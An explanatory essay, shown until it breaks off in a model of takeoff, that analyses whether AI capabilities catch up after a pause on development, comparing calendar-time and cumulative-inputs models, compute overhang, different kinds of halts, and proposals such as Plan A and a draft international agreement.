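# Whether progress catches up after an AI pause: accumulated inputs versus calendar time

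## What is in dispute when an AI pause ends

An AI pause, or halt, is a period in which developers stop some of the work that makes AI systems more capable. It may cover the largest training runs, all research aimed at new capabilities, or the growth of the chip supply as well. The question is how late the systems that developers would have built during the pause will arrive once work resumes. They may be late by the full length of the pause. Or progress may jump back towards where it would have been, in which case the pause causes little delay and compresses a long stretch of change into a short one.

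Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, reduces the disagreement to two simplified models. In one, there is an underlying progress curve, and developers catch up to it once nothing holds them back. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length *t* delays capabilities by *t*.

The catch-up picture amounts to a *calendar-time model*, in which the date alone determines the level of capability. The other picture follows most naturally from a *cumulative-inputs model*, in which capability depends on the total that developers have put in so far (computing, experiments, ideas, money), and a pause means losing the inputs they would have added during it. Capability at date $d$ is $f(d)$ in the calendar-time model and $g(X(d))$ in the cumulative-inputs model, where $X(d)$ is the running total of inputs. A pause can make $X(d)$ much smaller than it would otherwise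 have been at a given date, which lowers capability only in the cumulative-inputs model.

### A toy example

Suppose an index of AI capability doubles every six months and stands at 1 when a twelve-month halt begins. The table gives the month, counted from the start of the halt, in which the index reaches each later level.

| Capability level | No halt | Calendar-time model | Cumulative-inputs model |
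|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |

In the calendar-time model, the index jumps fourfold on the day the pause ends, and everything afterwards happens on the old schedule. *Retained delay* is how much later a given milestone arrives because of a pause, in months or as a share of the pause's length. Here it is zero for level 4 and above, but six months for level 2, which was due in month 6 and can't be reached until month 12. So even if progress fully catches up after a pause, milestones due during the pause still arrive late, and anyone worried about a particular capability needs to know whether it was due during the pause or after it.

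In the cumulative-inputs column, every milestone comes twelve months late, for a retained delay of 100 percent. This result doesn't follow from the cumulative-inputs model alone. It also assumes that every input stopped and then restarted at its earlier rate. If developers have more chips after the pause than before it, they accumulate inputs faster and recover some of the lost time, even though capability still depends only on totals. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab whose compute keeps growing while its research stands still. The lab reaches its next milestone late by the full length of the pause, but the final one late by less.

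*Catch-up* is progress after a pause that is faster than progress on the no-pause path at the same capability level. It comes in degrees. If capability in the toy example doubled every three months after the halt until it regained the old curve, level 2 would arrive nine months late, level 4 six months late, level 8 three months late, and level 16 on time. The retained delay from a single pause would therefore depend on the milestone used to measure it. Stein-Perlman places the truth "somewhere in the middle" of the two models but says he does not know where.

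### What developers accumulate

*Compute* is the input that comes up most often. Gan uses the word to mean specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them, but people also use it to mean the computing work the chips do. A developer can use compute to serve customers, which the field calls inference, or for research and development (*R&D compute*), which covers experiments, AI systems that do research, and training. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used for machine-learning training runs has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

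A *training run* is the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. Current systems have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Pretraining is the first stage of a run and usually the largest. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

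A stock is an accumulated total, such as all the training compute a developer has ever spent, and a flow is a rate, such as training compute spent per year. Chips that serve customers through a twelve-month halt are still available when it ends, but the experiments they could have run that year have been missed. Much of the argument about catch-up is over whether the remaining chips or the missed experiments matter more.

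A model's capability depends on software efficiency as well as training compute. *Software efficiency* is how much capability current methods get from a unit of training compute, and *algorithmic progress* is the growth of that efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a line relating training compute to capability. A new technique, such as a better filter for training data, shifts the line so that the same capability takes less compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, and many researchers use it as a stand-in for capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP with this year's methods matches a run of $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with last year's.

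### Overhang

If some of these inputs keep growing during a pause while developers cannot use them, unused capacity builds up, which is called *overhang*. Stein-Perlman defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission, especially by scaling up training compute. He suggests measuring it in factors of ten of training compute. Overhang can also consist of methods. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses a proposed deal between the United States and China under which companies could keep inventing and publishing algorithms, while an international body decided which ones were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could then adopt the whole backlog almost at once.

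AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* defines overhang slightly differently, as the gap between capabilities under a pause and what they could be if the pause "had never been enacted, or were completely lifted". These two conditions give the same gap only if the calendar-time model is right. In month 12 of the toy example, the index would be 4 without a halt, so the shortfall against the no-halt path is fourfold in both models. But lifting the halt that month would take developers straight to 4 in the calendar-time model and leave them at 1 in the accumulated-inputs model. The shortfall is overhang only in the first case, because only there could developers close it quickly.

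Overhang also does no harm while unused. Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if developers can largely catch up and either the limit ends suddenly or they find a way around it. He says a limit could end suddenly if it expires without renewal, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a shock about a foreign rival's progress. None of these is inevitable, and a government could release the overhang gradually by raising the limit in steps. He therefore calls the common claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong". It does not hold for policies that raise the price of compute or slow the spread of ideas, and it may not hold even for a limit on training compute, the central case.

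Although a fast rebound leaves AI no further ahead than it would have been without the pause, people object to it because some months are more valuable than others. Stein-Perlman thinks safety researchers can do more in a month when the models they have are close to the dangerous ones. A pause followed by a jump adds months while models are less capable and removes months when they are approaching dangerous capability.

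### Three different halts

"Pause" can mean at least three things, and they leave very different inputs growing.

A halt of *large training runs only* is the narrowest. Developers stop, or stop enlarging, the biggest runs, and carry on with smaller experiments, new methods, chip purchases and sales. If efficiency went on rising 3.5-fold a year through a twelve-month cap on the size of runs, a run at the cap would end the year with 3.5 times the effective compute it had at the start. That is probably somewhat generous, since Stein-Perlman points out that some algorithmic improvements only appear, or only pay, at larger scales. (A ban on releasing new models is narrower still. Developers who may train but not release go on learning from training.)

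A halt of *all capability research* also covers work on methods. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draft an agreement that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and restrict research into AI algorithms. They argue that both drive progress and that models of a fixed training size become more capable as methods and data improve. The coalition behind the agreement would track new chips and monitor their use, so the stock of chips could still grow. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a simpler domestic version in which a government would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for frontier training. The group still expects some progress, because companies might generate training data early and store it, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to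 run existing models.

Halting *chip growth as well* closes the largest remaining gap. The United States–China deal proposed by the same AI Futures Project, which Forethought criticises, shows how large that gap can be. The deal would hold back software progress from about 2030 while total compute grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, at least at first, with a ban on new chip factories and data centres while capability rises slowly through software.

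The bill before the US Congress that comes closest to a halt on chips would also leave research alone. According to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it would temporarily prohibit building new data centres and expanding old ones until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Its sponsors want it to slow AI development (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). But developers could keep training and experimenting with the chips they have, so the bill alone would stop one input while ideas kept accumulating.

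### What the calendar stands for

When AI capability rises in a straight line over time, it is because some other factor has been rising over the same period, not because time itself improves models. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that this factor will keep rising.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents can complete half of the time, and from 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that growth in compute drove the trend. In their model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. When they use OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the date at which agents can complete month-long tasks half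 of the time moves from 2029 to 2033. That forecast assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and not on the supply of researchers, which is contestable. The delay would differ under other assumptions, but it would still come from the inputs, because the same number of years has passed by any given date in both forecasts.

In effect, the calendar-time model assumes that the important inputs keep growing during a pause and that developers can use them as soon as it ends. A pause that stopped only large training runs might come close to meeting these conditions. If a pause froze research, chips and money together, there would be no reason to expect the model to hold. Predicting whether progress would catch up after a proposed pause therefore requires knowing which inputs the pause would stop.

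People who agree on which inputs accumulate during a pause can still disagree about catch-up, because those inputs may not convert into capability at once. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with a run of the same size. If it would have been only a little weaker, then compute accounts for most of the capability, and a developer who emerges from a pause with plenty of chips can leap ahead. If it would have been far weaker, then the methods and know-how developed in the years between were essential, and it matters whether the pause let people develop them. He also asks whether a leading developer could quickly carry out a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP without wasting most of the compute. He suspects that it would go better for a team that had done a run a tenth of the size a year before, which is one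 reason he doubts that catch-up could ever be complete.

By late 2026, leading developers were voluntarily delaying training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and argues for slowing down instead. Anthropic is delaying one large training run for at least six weeks while research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a modelled retained delay of only two to three days.

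## The case that a pause is erased

Many opponents of an AI pause think it would buy very little time. Progress would jump when it ended, and people would meet much the same systems on much the same dates, with less practice on the weaker models in between. The argument needs four premises:

1. Chips keep getting cheaper and more numerous while the pause lasts.
2. Methods keep improving, because researchers can test them on models small enough to be legal.
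3. Money waits. Investors who would have paid for the forbidden training runs pay for them once the ban lifts.
4. Developers can quickly turn the chips, methods and money into capability.

Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years and all four premises hold. When the ban ends, developers have two more years of progress in chips and methods to draw on, and backers willing to pay for a run as large as would have been normal by then without the ban. They complete that run within a few months, and capability returns to its old curve, as the calendar-time model predicts.

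A full return, though, requires each input to reach the level it would have reached with no pause. If chips and methods improve at half their usual rate during the ban, they still "keep improving", so the first two premises are true as written, but developers end up behind where they would have been.

### The 2023 debate

The argument became prominent in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Later that year, the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) summarised the debate and noted that the organisers could find nobody to defend a six-month pause.

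In Alexander's account, AI improves because people invent better methods and because hardware gets cheaper. A six-month pause might slow methods very slightly, since researchers would have fewer big models to test them on, but it would not slow hardware at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use half a year of accumulated progress, turning gradual improvement into one large jump. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find faults while systems are still fairly simple. Alexander was summarizing other people's positions in 2023, and he does not oppose slowing down today. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he backs the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes him as supporting advocacy for a global pause.

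In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) estimates how much hardware would improve during a pause. Most pause proposals leave out chip research, which is politically hard to stop because the same processors are used in consumer electronics and science. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments lifted the ban all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. A gradual exit would only partly help, since the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than without a pause. Belrose also doubts that governments would keep to a careful schedule, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and pressure to end it would grow.

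These figures support a jump, but a much smaller one than the argument needs. On the estimate that Gan cites, training compute has doubled every six months, so a 16-fold gain equals two years of growth. A ten-year pause in which only the price of computing improved would leave developers about eight years behind the trend in training compute. This assumes that the trend would have lasted the whole decade, increasing training compute a millionfold. If growth would have slowed anyway, the 16-fold gain would make up more of the loss. Over a six-month pause, cheaper chips would add about 15 percent to training compute that would otherwise have doubled.

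So most of the jump has to come from something other than cheaper chips. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, effective compute grows about 14-fold. Measured in doublings, cheaper chips supply about a tenth of that growth, better methods a little under half, and higher spending on training most of the rest. The figures cover different periods and the split is rough, but it suggests that the argument depends far more on better methods and higher spending than on the hardware prices that Belrose stressed.

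Matthew Barnett argued that the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump when it ends, so governments that expect the jump may be afraid to lift the pause. They might extend it repeatedly or lift it very slowly. According to Alexander, Barnett thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, with disastrous use of the stored-up compute, or need ever harsher international pressure to sustain it. If governments do react with fear, the prospect of catch-up makes the delay longer. Barnett's objection that a pause would delay AI too much is therefore nearly the opposite of the claim that it would gain no time.

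### Calero's critical windows

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, gives a version of the argument that does not require progress to catch up fully. A *critical window* is a range of capability, just short of the dangerous range, in which preparation does the most good. For the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended, this is where researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones and get the most help from AI. For unemployment, it may be the point at which AI starts to displace workers and political support for a response is strongest. The edges are blurred, and people may not know that they are inside a window, but a slowdown should still aim to maximise the useful time spent there.

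If developers pause training runs above some level of capability for six months, well before the window, and progress then resumes at its old rate, every later advance arrives six months later than it would have. Developers enter and leave the window six months later, so they spend no more time in it.

Calero thinks the real result would be worse. Chips and methods improve during the pause, so afterwards the same budget pays for a larger training run and each unit of compute yields more capability. Higher expected returns on training runs then attract more money. As a result, capability grows faster than it would have without the pause, an effect he calls "snap back". If developers cross the critical window during this faster growth, they spend less time in it than if nobody had paused.

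He concedes that the curve does not return all the way to where it would have been without the pause. The earlier toy example, with six-month doublings and a twelve-month halt at level 1, shows how a pause can delay every milestone between two levels and still shorten the time developers spend between them. The table gives that time in months.

| Window | No halt | Old rate resumes | Double rate until the old curve is regained | Immediate return to the old curve |
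|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 to 16 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 to 32 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At the double rate, levels 4 and 8 both arrive late, but the time between them halves. A window that starts at level 16 is unaffected, because the overhang has run out by then. Calero argues more generally that an early slowdown does more harm if it is long or severe, and less if the window lies far beyond the slowdown's end.

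The result depends heavily on when the halt falls. Suppose the window runs from 4 to 8 and the same twelve-month halt begins as the index reaches 4. Developers then spend twelve months in the window instead of six, even if capability jumps back to the old curve on the day the halt ends. A halt can therefore add a lot of useful time even when progress catches up completely.

In 2023 Alexander called a pause timed this way a "Surgical Pause", but noted that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close. Calero shares this worry and prefers a slowdown that starts before the window and lasts through it, such as a cap on training compute that rises over time, combined with limits on R&D compute. He allows that a full pause could still be right if harm begins abruptly at some capability level, if preparation is not much more useful near the danger, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation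 needs more time than a slowdown would provide.

The argument also assumes that months inside the window are beneficial. Calero admits that they carry risks, such as the theft of a model, and may do net harm if nobody uses them to prepare. In Gan's model, time spent with capable systems is a hazard, so catching up quickly can reduce risk. A lab that pauses early holds a fairly safe model while its compute grows, then spends less time at later, riskier levels of capability. In one example, a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. Gan assumes that the danger of advancing rises in proportion to speed. If it rose more steeply, rapid catch-up could add risk.

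### Which halts leave the premises standing

The case for a full return is much stronger for some halts than for others.

| What stops | Chips | Methods | Money | Quick conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | Holds | Mostly holds | Uncertain | Weaker, with no practice on larger runs |
| All capability research | Holds | Fails | Uncertain | Weaker still, with no recent experiments |
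| Research and chip growth | Fails | Fails | Doubtful, with little to invest in | Little new to convert |
| New data centres only | Mostly fails | Holds | Doubtful | Holds for existing chips |

The argument is strongest when the pause is a ban on large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But Calero thinks that training models to reason at length would not have worked meaningfully on a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, however much research compute went into it.

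A halt on research stops methods from improving, to the extent that governments can enforce it, but chips can still improve. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a two-year pause that everyone obeys cuts the trailing developer's catch-up time from 12 months to less than 6, because compute keeps growing. But Calero expects chip progress to continue at full pace only through a short pause of six months, and to weaken under limits on research that last five years, because slower AI progress reduces demand for chips and chip makers improve largely by producing in volume.

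Governments could also try to remove the chips when a pause ends. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes such a provision in Plan A, the deal that Alexander backs. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the compute built since it began. To make this possible, they would give each other kill switches or build new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a war.

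Forethought's concern about that deal is that stored-up compute could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Forethought calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than without the deal, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

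Even a speed-up this extreme would not erase the delay. Suppose the explosion would have begun at the start of 2030 and lasted a year, but the deal holds it off until the start of 2033. It then finishes in January 2033 instead of at the end of 2030, about two years late. Speeding up the explosion can never save more than the year it would have taken. If the deal held until 2040, the explosion would take only hours but would still finish nine years late. Someone who fears that speed can reasonably object to the outcome.

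### Resuming in a worse position

A different objection, easily confused with this one, has become prominent in 2026. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, written in March, opposes the data-centre moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. He thinks AI is developing under unusually lucky conditions, in which several private companies share the lead and democracies control most of the supply chain. There is also "little to no" compute overhang, because the breakthroughs came about as early as the available chips allowed and hardware still limits further jumps. He argues that a pause would "reshuffle the deck". Investors who lose money once may leave the field to others, and if only the United States stopped, compute, capital and talent would eventually regroup elsewhere.

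In November, Leicht (2026) again called it a blunder to halt progress and resume "in a worse position later on" (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*). He is more open to *pacing*, which means choosing how fast development proceeds. He worries about who builds advanced AI after a pause and under what controls, but he doesn't argue in either essay that a pause would gain no time.

Leicht's reasons count against the money premise. He expects a ban on new data centres to crash the AI market. In a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to his March essay, he adds that the industry's financial and corporate structures probably would not survive a pause and that some compute would go to other uses. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), which also opposes pausing, goes further and argues that investment depends on momentum, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter",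 with only the slow improvement of chips left to drive progress. It is hard to believe both that a pause would ruin the investment boom and that waiting money would fund an immediate leap when the same pause ended.

The reply itself rejects the comparison with a reshuffled deck, since a pause is meant to give people time to improve the situation. It also holds that overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI systems replace human researchers. Spare chips would presumably strengthen that acceleration, because developers could run more AI researchers on them. But the four premises leave out the help that models give before they replace researchers. Without a pause, each generation of models would have helped to build the next. Developers who come out of a pause have not had that help, so even with plentiful chips and willing investors they may lack methods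 that the missing models would have helped them find.

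## The case that a pause delays everything after it

People who expect a lasting delay argue that developers would lose more than help from earlier models, because none of the inputs to AI progress grows on its own. Chip makers build factories because they expect orders, and investors pay for research because they expect products to sell. A pause lowers those expectations, so the supply of chips, methods and money should grow more slowly while it lasts.

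Someone can hold this view and still accept that some overhang would build up. The main effect of a pause is to stop work, and the rebound is a side effect, so opponents have to show that the rebound matters more. The main effect is also larger for anyone who expects dangerous systems soon, because those systems may otherwise arrive during the pause. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. If the early end of that range is right, a three-year pause would delay the systems that people worry about.

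### Less demand for every input

Research on new capabilities can use most of a developer's chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for such research and 19 percent for serving customers. If a pause prohibited this research, the company would have much less reason to order chips. Its suppliers would then have less reason to expand production or design better processors, and fewer people would train for jobs in the field.

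If a two-year pause halves the growth rates of chips, methods and spending, developers end it with one year's worth of normal growth. Even if they can use all of that growth at once, they are still a year behind. A sharp jump after a pause is more plausible when the pause holds back only one input, because the others will have kept growing.

How far demand falls depends on how long people expect the pause to last. Chip makers make commitments years ahead, so their research budgets might not shrink for some time, and few students would choose another career because of a six-month pause. If the pause had a fixed end date, manufacturers could even build in preparation for its end. This fits Calero's expectation that chip progress would slow only under limits that last for years.

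Both sides have cited the chip shortage of 2023. One side argues that manufacturers were cautious even in a boom, so they would be even more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying chips for training. The other argues that buyers were queuing for chips, so factories would stay busy if some buyers dropped out. The second argument seems right for a short pause, since output need not fall until the queue clears. In a longer pause, decisions about new factories matter more, and the first argument becomes more plausible.

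### Steps that cannot overlap

Much of the work is also serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. A chip maker can't equip a factory before building it, and researchers can't learn from a training run that hasn't happened. Spare chips shorten only some of these steps.

Suppose an advance would have taken $T$ months without a pause, and a share $s$ of that time goes on steps that extra compute can't shorten. With $k$ times as much compute, the work takes

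$$T\left(s + \frac{1-s}{k}\right)$$

months. Take a two-year halt on all the relevant work and a milestone that was due on the day it ends, so that $T$ is 24. Developers start that work only when the halt is over, and the milestone is late by however long the work then takes. If they have ten times as much compute and half of the time is serial, that is about 13 months, for a retained delay of 55 percent. If 80 percent is serial, it is nearly 20 months, or 82 percent. Even unlimited compute would bring these figures down only to 12 and 19 months.

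These shares are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. It also depends on the pause covering the serial steps, because any steps researchers complete during the pause won't need to be done afterward.

The same arithmetic applies to the fear that a rebound would rush developers through the most dangerous range of capability. If the final stretch before superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything) would take two years without a pause, and a rebound shortens it to 20 months, safety researchers lose only four months. If a rebound shortens it to 13 months, they lose almost a year, which is serious. People who already expect a short final stretch have less reason to worry about this, since developers would have to use up the overhang within months to shorten it much.

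### Progress that feeds on itself

A third argument is that AI progress helps produce further progress. Writing for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman argues that a very large run goes better after a slightly smaller one, and he describes several other feedback loops. Revenue from AI products funds further spending, and the promise of better products attracts investors. Researchers want to work at labs that are advancing and may leave those that aren't. Models speed up research and provide data, both by generating it and through records of their use. He notes that frightening capabilities could slow progress by prompting governments or companies to hold back, but he thinks the loops speed it up on balance, which makes full catch-up less realistic.

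Small experiments are a poor substitute for some of this experience, since some methods bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The design might make a run 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOP and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Researchers limited to small runs might discard such a method, and would then have to discover its value after the pause.

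Most pauses would weaken these loops but not stop them. Companies could still sell their existing models, so revenue would continue, though it might stop growing as customers ran out of new uses. Existing models could still help researchers, but better ones would not replace them. The argument about large runs is therefore the strongest of these, because a ban on them removes the practice completely.

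### If only the largest runs stop

The most serious objection is that a real pause would probably cover only the largest training runs. Demand for chips would stay strong, since people also buy them to run existing models, play video games and control robots. Work on methods would continue too, and some of it needs little compute. Hobbyists, for example, have done much to make language models run faster on ordinary computers. A pause might even attract new investment, because companies behind the leaders could use the time to reach the frontier and compete when the pause ended.

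One calculation from the online debate puts the stored-up gain from a three-year pause at about 32,000-fold. It assumes that three new generations of Nvidia graphics processors, each four times as good as the last, would give a 64-fold gain. It then multiplies this by an equal gain from better methods and an eightfold increase in the budget for the largest training run.

An estimate that counts three new chip generations in a three-year pause is far too high, because Nvidia has taken about two years over each recent generation. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as Belrose estimated, chips contribute a factor of about 2.3 over the pause. Methods that improve 3.5-fold a year contribute about 43. With the same eightfold increase in budgets, the total is roughly 790-fold. Without a pause, effective compute growing 14-fold a year would have risen about 2,700-fold. Developers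 would therefore recover about two and a half of the three years and end up about six months behind.

On these assumptions the objection largely succeeds, because methods advance at full speed and investors are ready to pay for a run eight times as expensive as any before. If methods instead improve at half their usual rate, for lack of large experiments, and budgets stay flat, the gain is only about 15-fold. That is one year of normal growth, which leaves two years of delay. Neither figure includes the time developers would need to relearn how to do very large runs.

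Labs might respond to a ban by moving staff from large runs to work on methods, which would help progress catch up afterwards. In his essay for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman doubts that this would speed up that work much, because a lab that could easily make faster progress on methods would presumably be doing so already. The same argument applies, less strongly, to the worry that a ban would steer researchers towards entirely different designs that need far less compute. Companies already have good reasons to look for such designs, but a ban on the main alternative would give them another.

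The case for lasting delay is much stronger when a pause also stops the work that would otherwise prepare for the next run.

### Stopping more of the inputs

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both do more than cap large training runs, but they allow different inputs to AI progress to continue.

| Input | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
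| New AI chips | Production continues, with tracking | Production continues, under joint control |
| Large training runs | Stop above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Continue, below a rising limit on capability |
| Research on methods | Stops where it advances general AI | Continues in public, with limits on use |
| Sales of existing models | Continue | Continue |
| Better models to help researchers | Stop | Arrive gradually until the mid-2030s |

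Scher and colleagues would restrict research, a step they call unfortunate, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold a year. If that trend continued, inspectors would have to look for clusters of chips a third as large each year to keep the same control over capability. After ten years, a model that now takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train would take less than $2 \times 10^{19}$. A single processor doing $10^{14}$ operations a second could finish that in about two days, and no system for monitoring data centres would catch it.

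They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would. A similar advance could weaken the agreement with little warning. So could success with an approach other than deep learning, which trains large neural networks and is the basis of current AI.

Developers have already completed runs larger than the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. No one could lawfully repeat such a run, so teams would lose practice at a scale they had already reached. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would check that they used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people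 have the skills for that research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

Chips are the main input that would keep growing under this agreement. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, but could use them to run existing models or to train narrow systems such as those for self-driving cars. The authors concede that these chips could help a country that broke the agreement move faster, but they accept that risk to preserve the benefits of current AI.

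Under Plan A, by contrast, the two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies would keep training new models, but both countries would hold those models below a shared capability limit, which they would raise together. Consumer hardware would not be controlled at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, tradable production quotas or redesigned chips might become necessary if output looked likely to roughly double.

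Plan A would also require companies to publish their research. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* that they should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Rivals could then read about any better method a company found, which would reduce the reward for finding one and so might slow the search. But publishing would also spread whatever researchers did find. Plan A therefore relies on controlling what people do with large clusters of chips, and does much less than the rival agreement to stop ideas from accumulating.

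### How each halt would end

Scher and colleagues set no date for lifting the restrictions. They suggest that governments wait until AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has had years of success and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project would also have to be in place. The halt could last for decades, long enough for lower demand to have a large effect. Developers would emerge with few new methods and no recent experience of large training runs. They might well have far more chips, but they would still face years of work that has to be done in sequence.

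Under Plan A, governments raise the limit until the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, and then pause. Those systems spend several years on alignment research under close guard. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are trustworthy, governments hand them control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and work on superintelligence begins soon afterwards. The timetable is flexible, and *Introducing Plan A* says that people should wait until 2100 if the systems advise it.

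In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, as Kokotajlo explained on Lawfare's podcast. That ten-year delay depends on governments enforcing the limit, because chips and published methods would keep accumulating in the meantime. If the deal failed in 2035, most of the remaining delay could disappear. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. A country that did so would expect to lose its own. Both countries' chip factories would also have to be destroyed, or the cheating country could soon rebuild.

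Each design could fail in a different way. A research ban that held for twenty years would leave much less to catch up on, but it would have to outlast many changes of government. *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which it says barely lasted two years. Its author prefers to finish within a decade or two, partly because a country might secretly build dangerous AI with the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors never found.

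## How much delay survives if compute keeps growing

If a government stops all research on new capabilities for a year but leaves chip makers alone, developers end the year with the same models and methods but far more compute. They should regain some of the lost time, but the arguments so far don't settle how much. Gan's model gives an amount, using a calculation short enough to check by hand. It is a cumulative-inputs model, so all the catch-up comes from the extra chips. If methods also improved during the pause, developers would regain more.

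Gan models the *takeoff period*, which starts with the Automated Coder, an AI system that fully automates software engineering, and ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Gan takes both milestones from the AI Futures Project, along with its estimate that developers at full speed would need 18 months to get from the first to the second. The same algebra applies to any other stretch of progress that follows the same law.

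### How compute becomes capability

Capability is an index $F$ that stands at 0 at the first milestone and at 1 at the second. It rises at the rate

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\dot{F}$ is the gain in capability per month. $K$ is a developer's total compute, and $x$ is the share used for capability research, which is one half in Gan's scenario. The exponent $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the pace of progress responds to research compute. Gan uses 1/2, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. $\phi(F)$ is the research productivity of a model with capability $F$. Better models do more of the research, so in the scenario $\phi$ rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

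Compute grows exponentially, as $K = K_0 e^{Gt}$, where $t$ is the number of months since the takeoff period began, $K_0$ is compute at that moment and $G$ is the growth rate. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The term $(xK)^{\varepsilon}$, which Gan calls research capacity, then grows at the slower rate $\gamma = \varepsilon G$ and doubles every twelve months.

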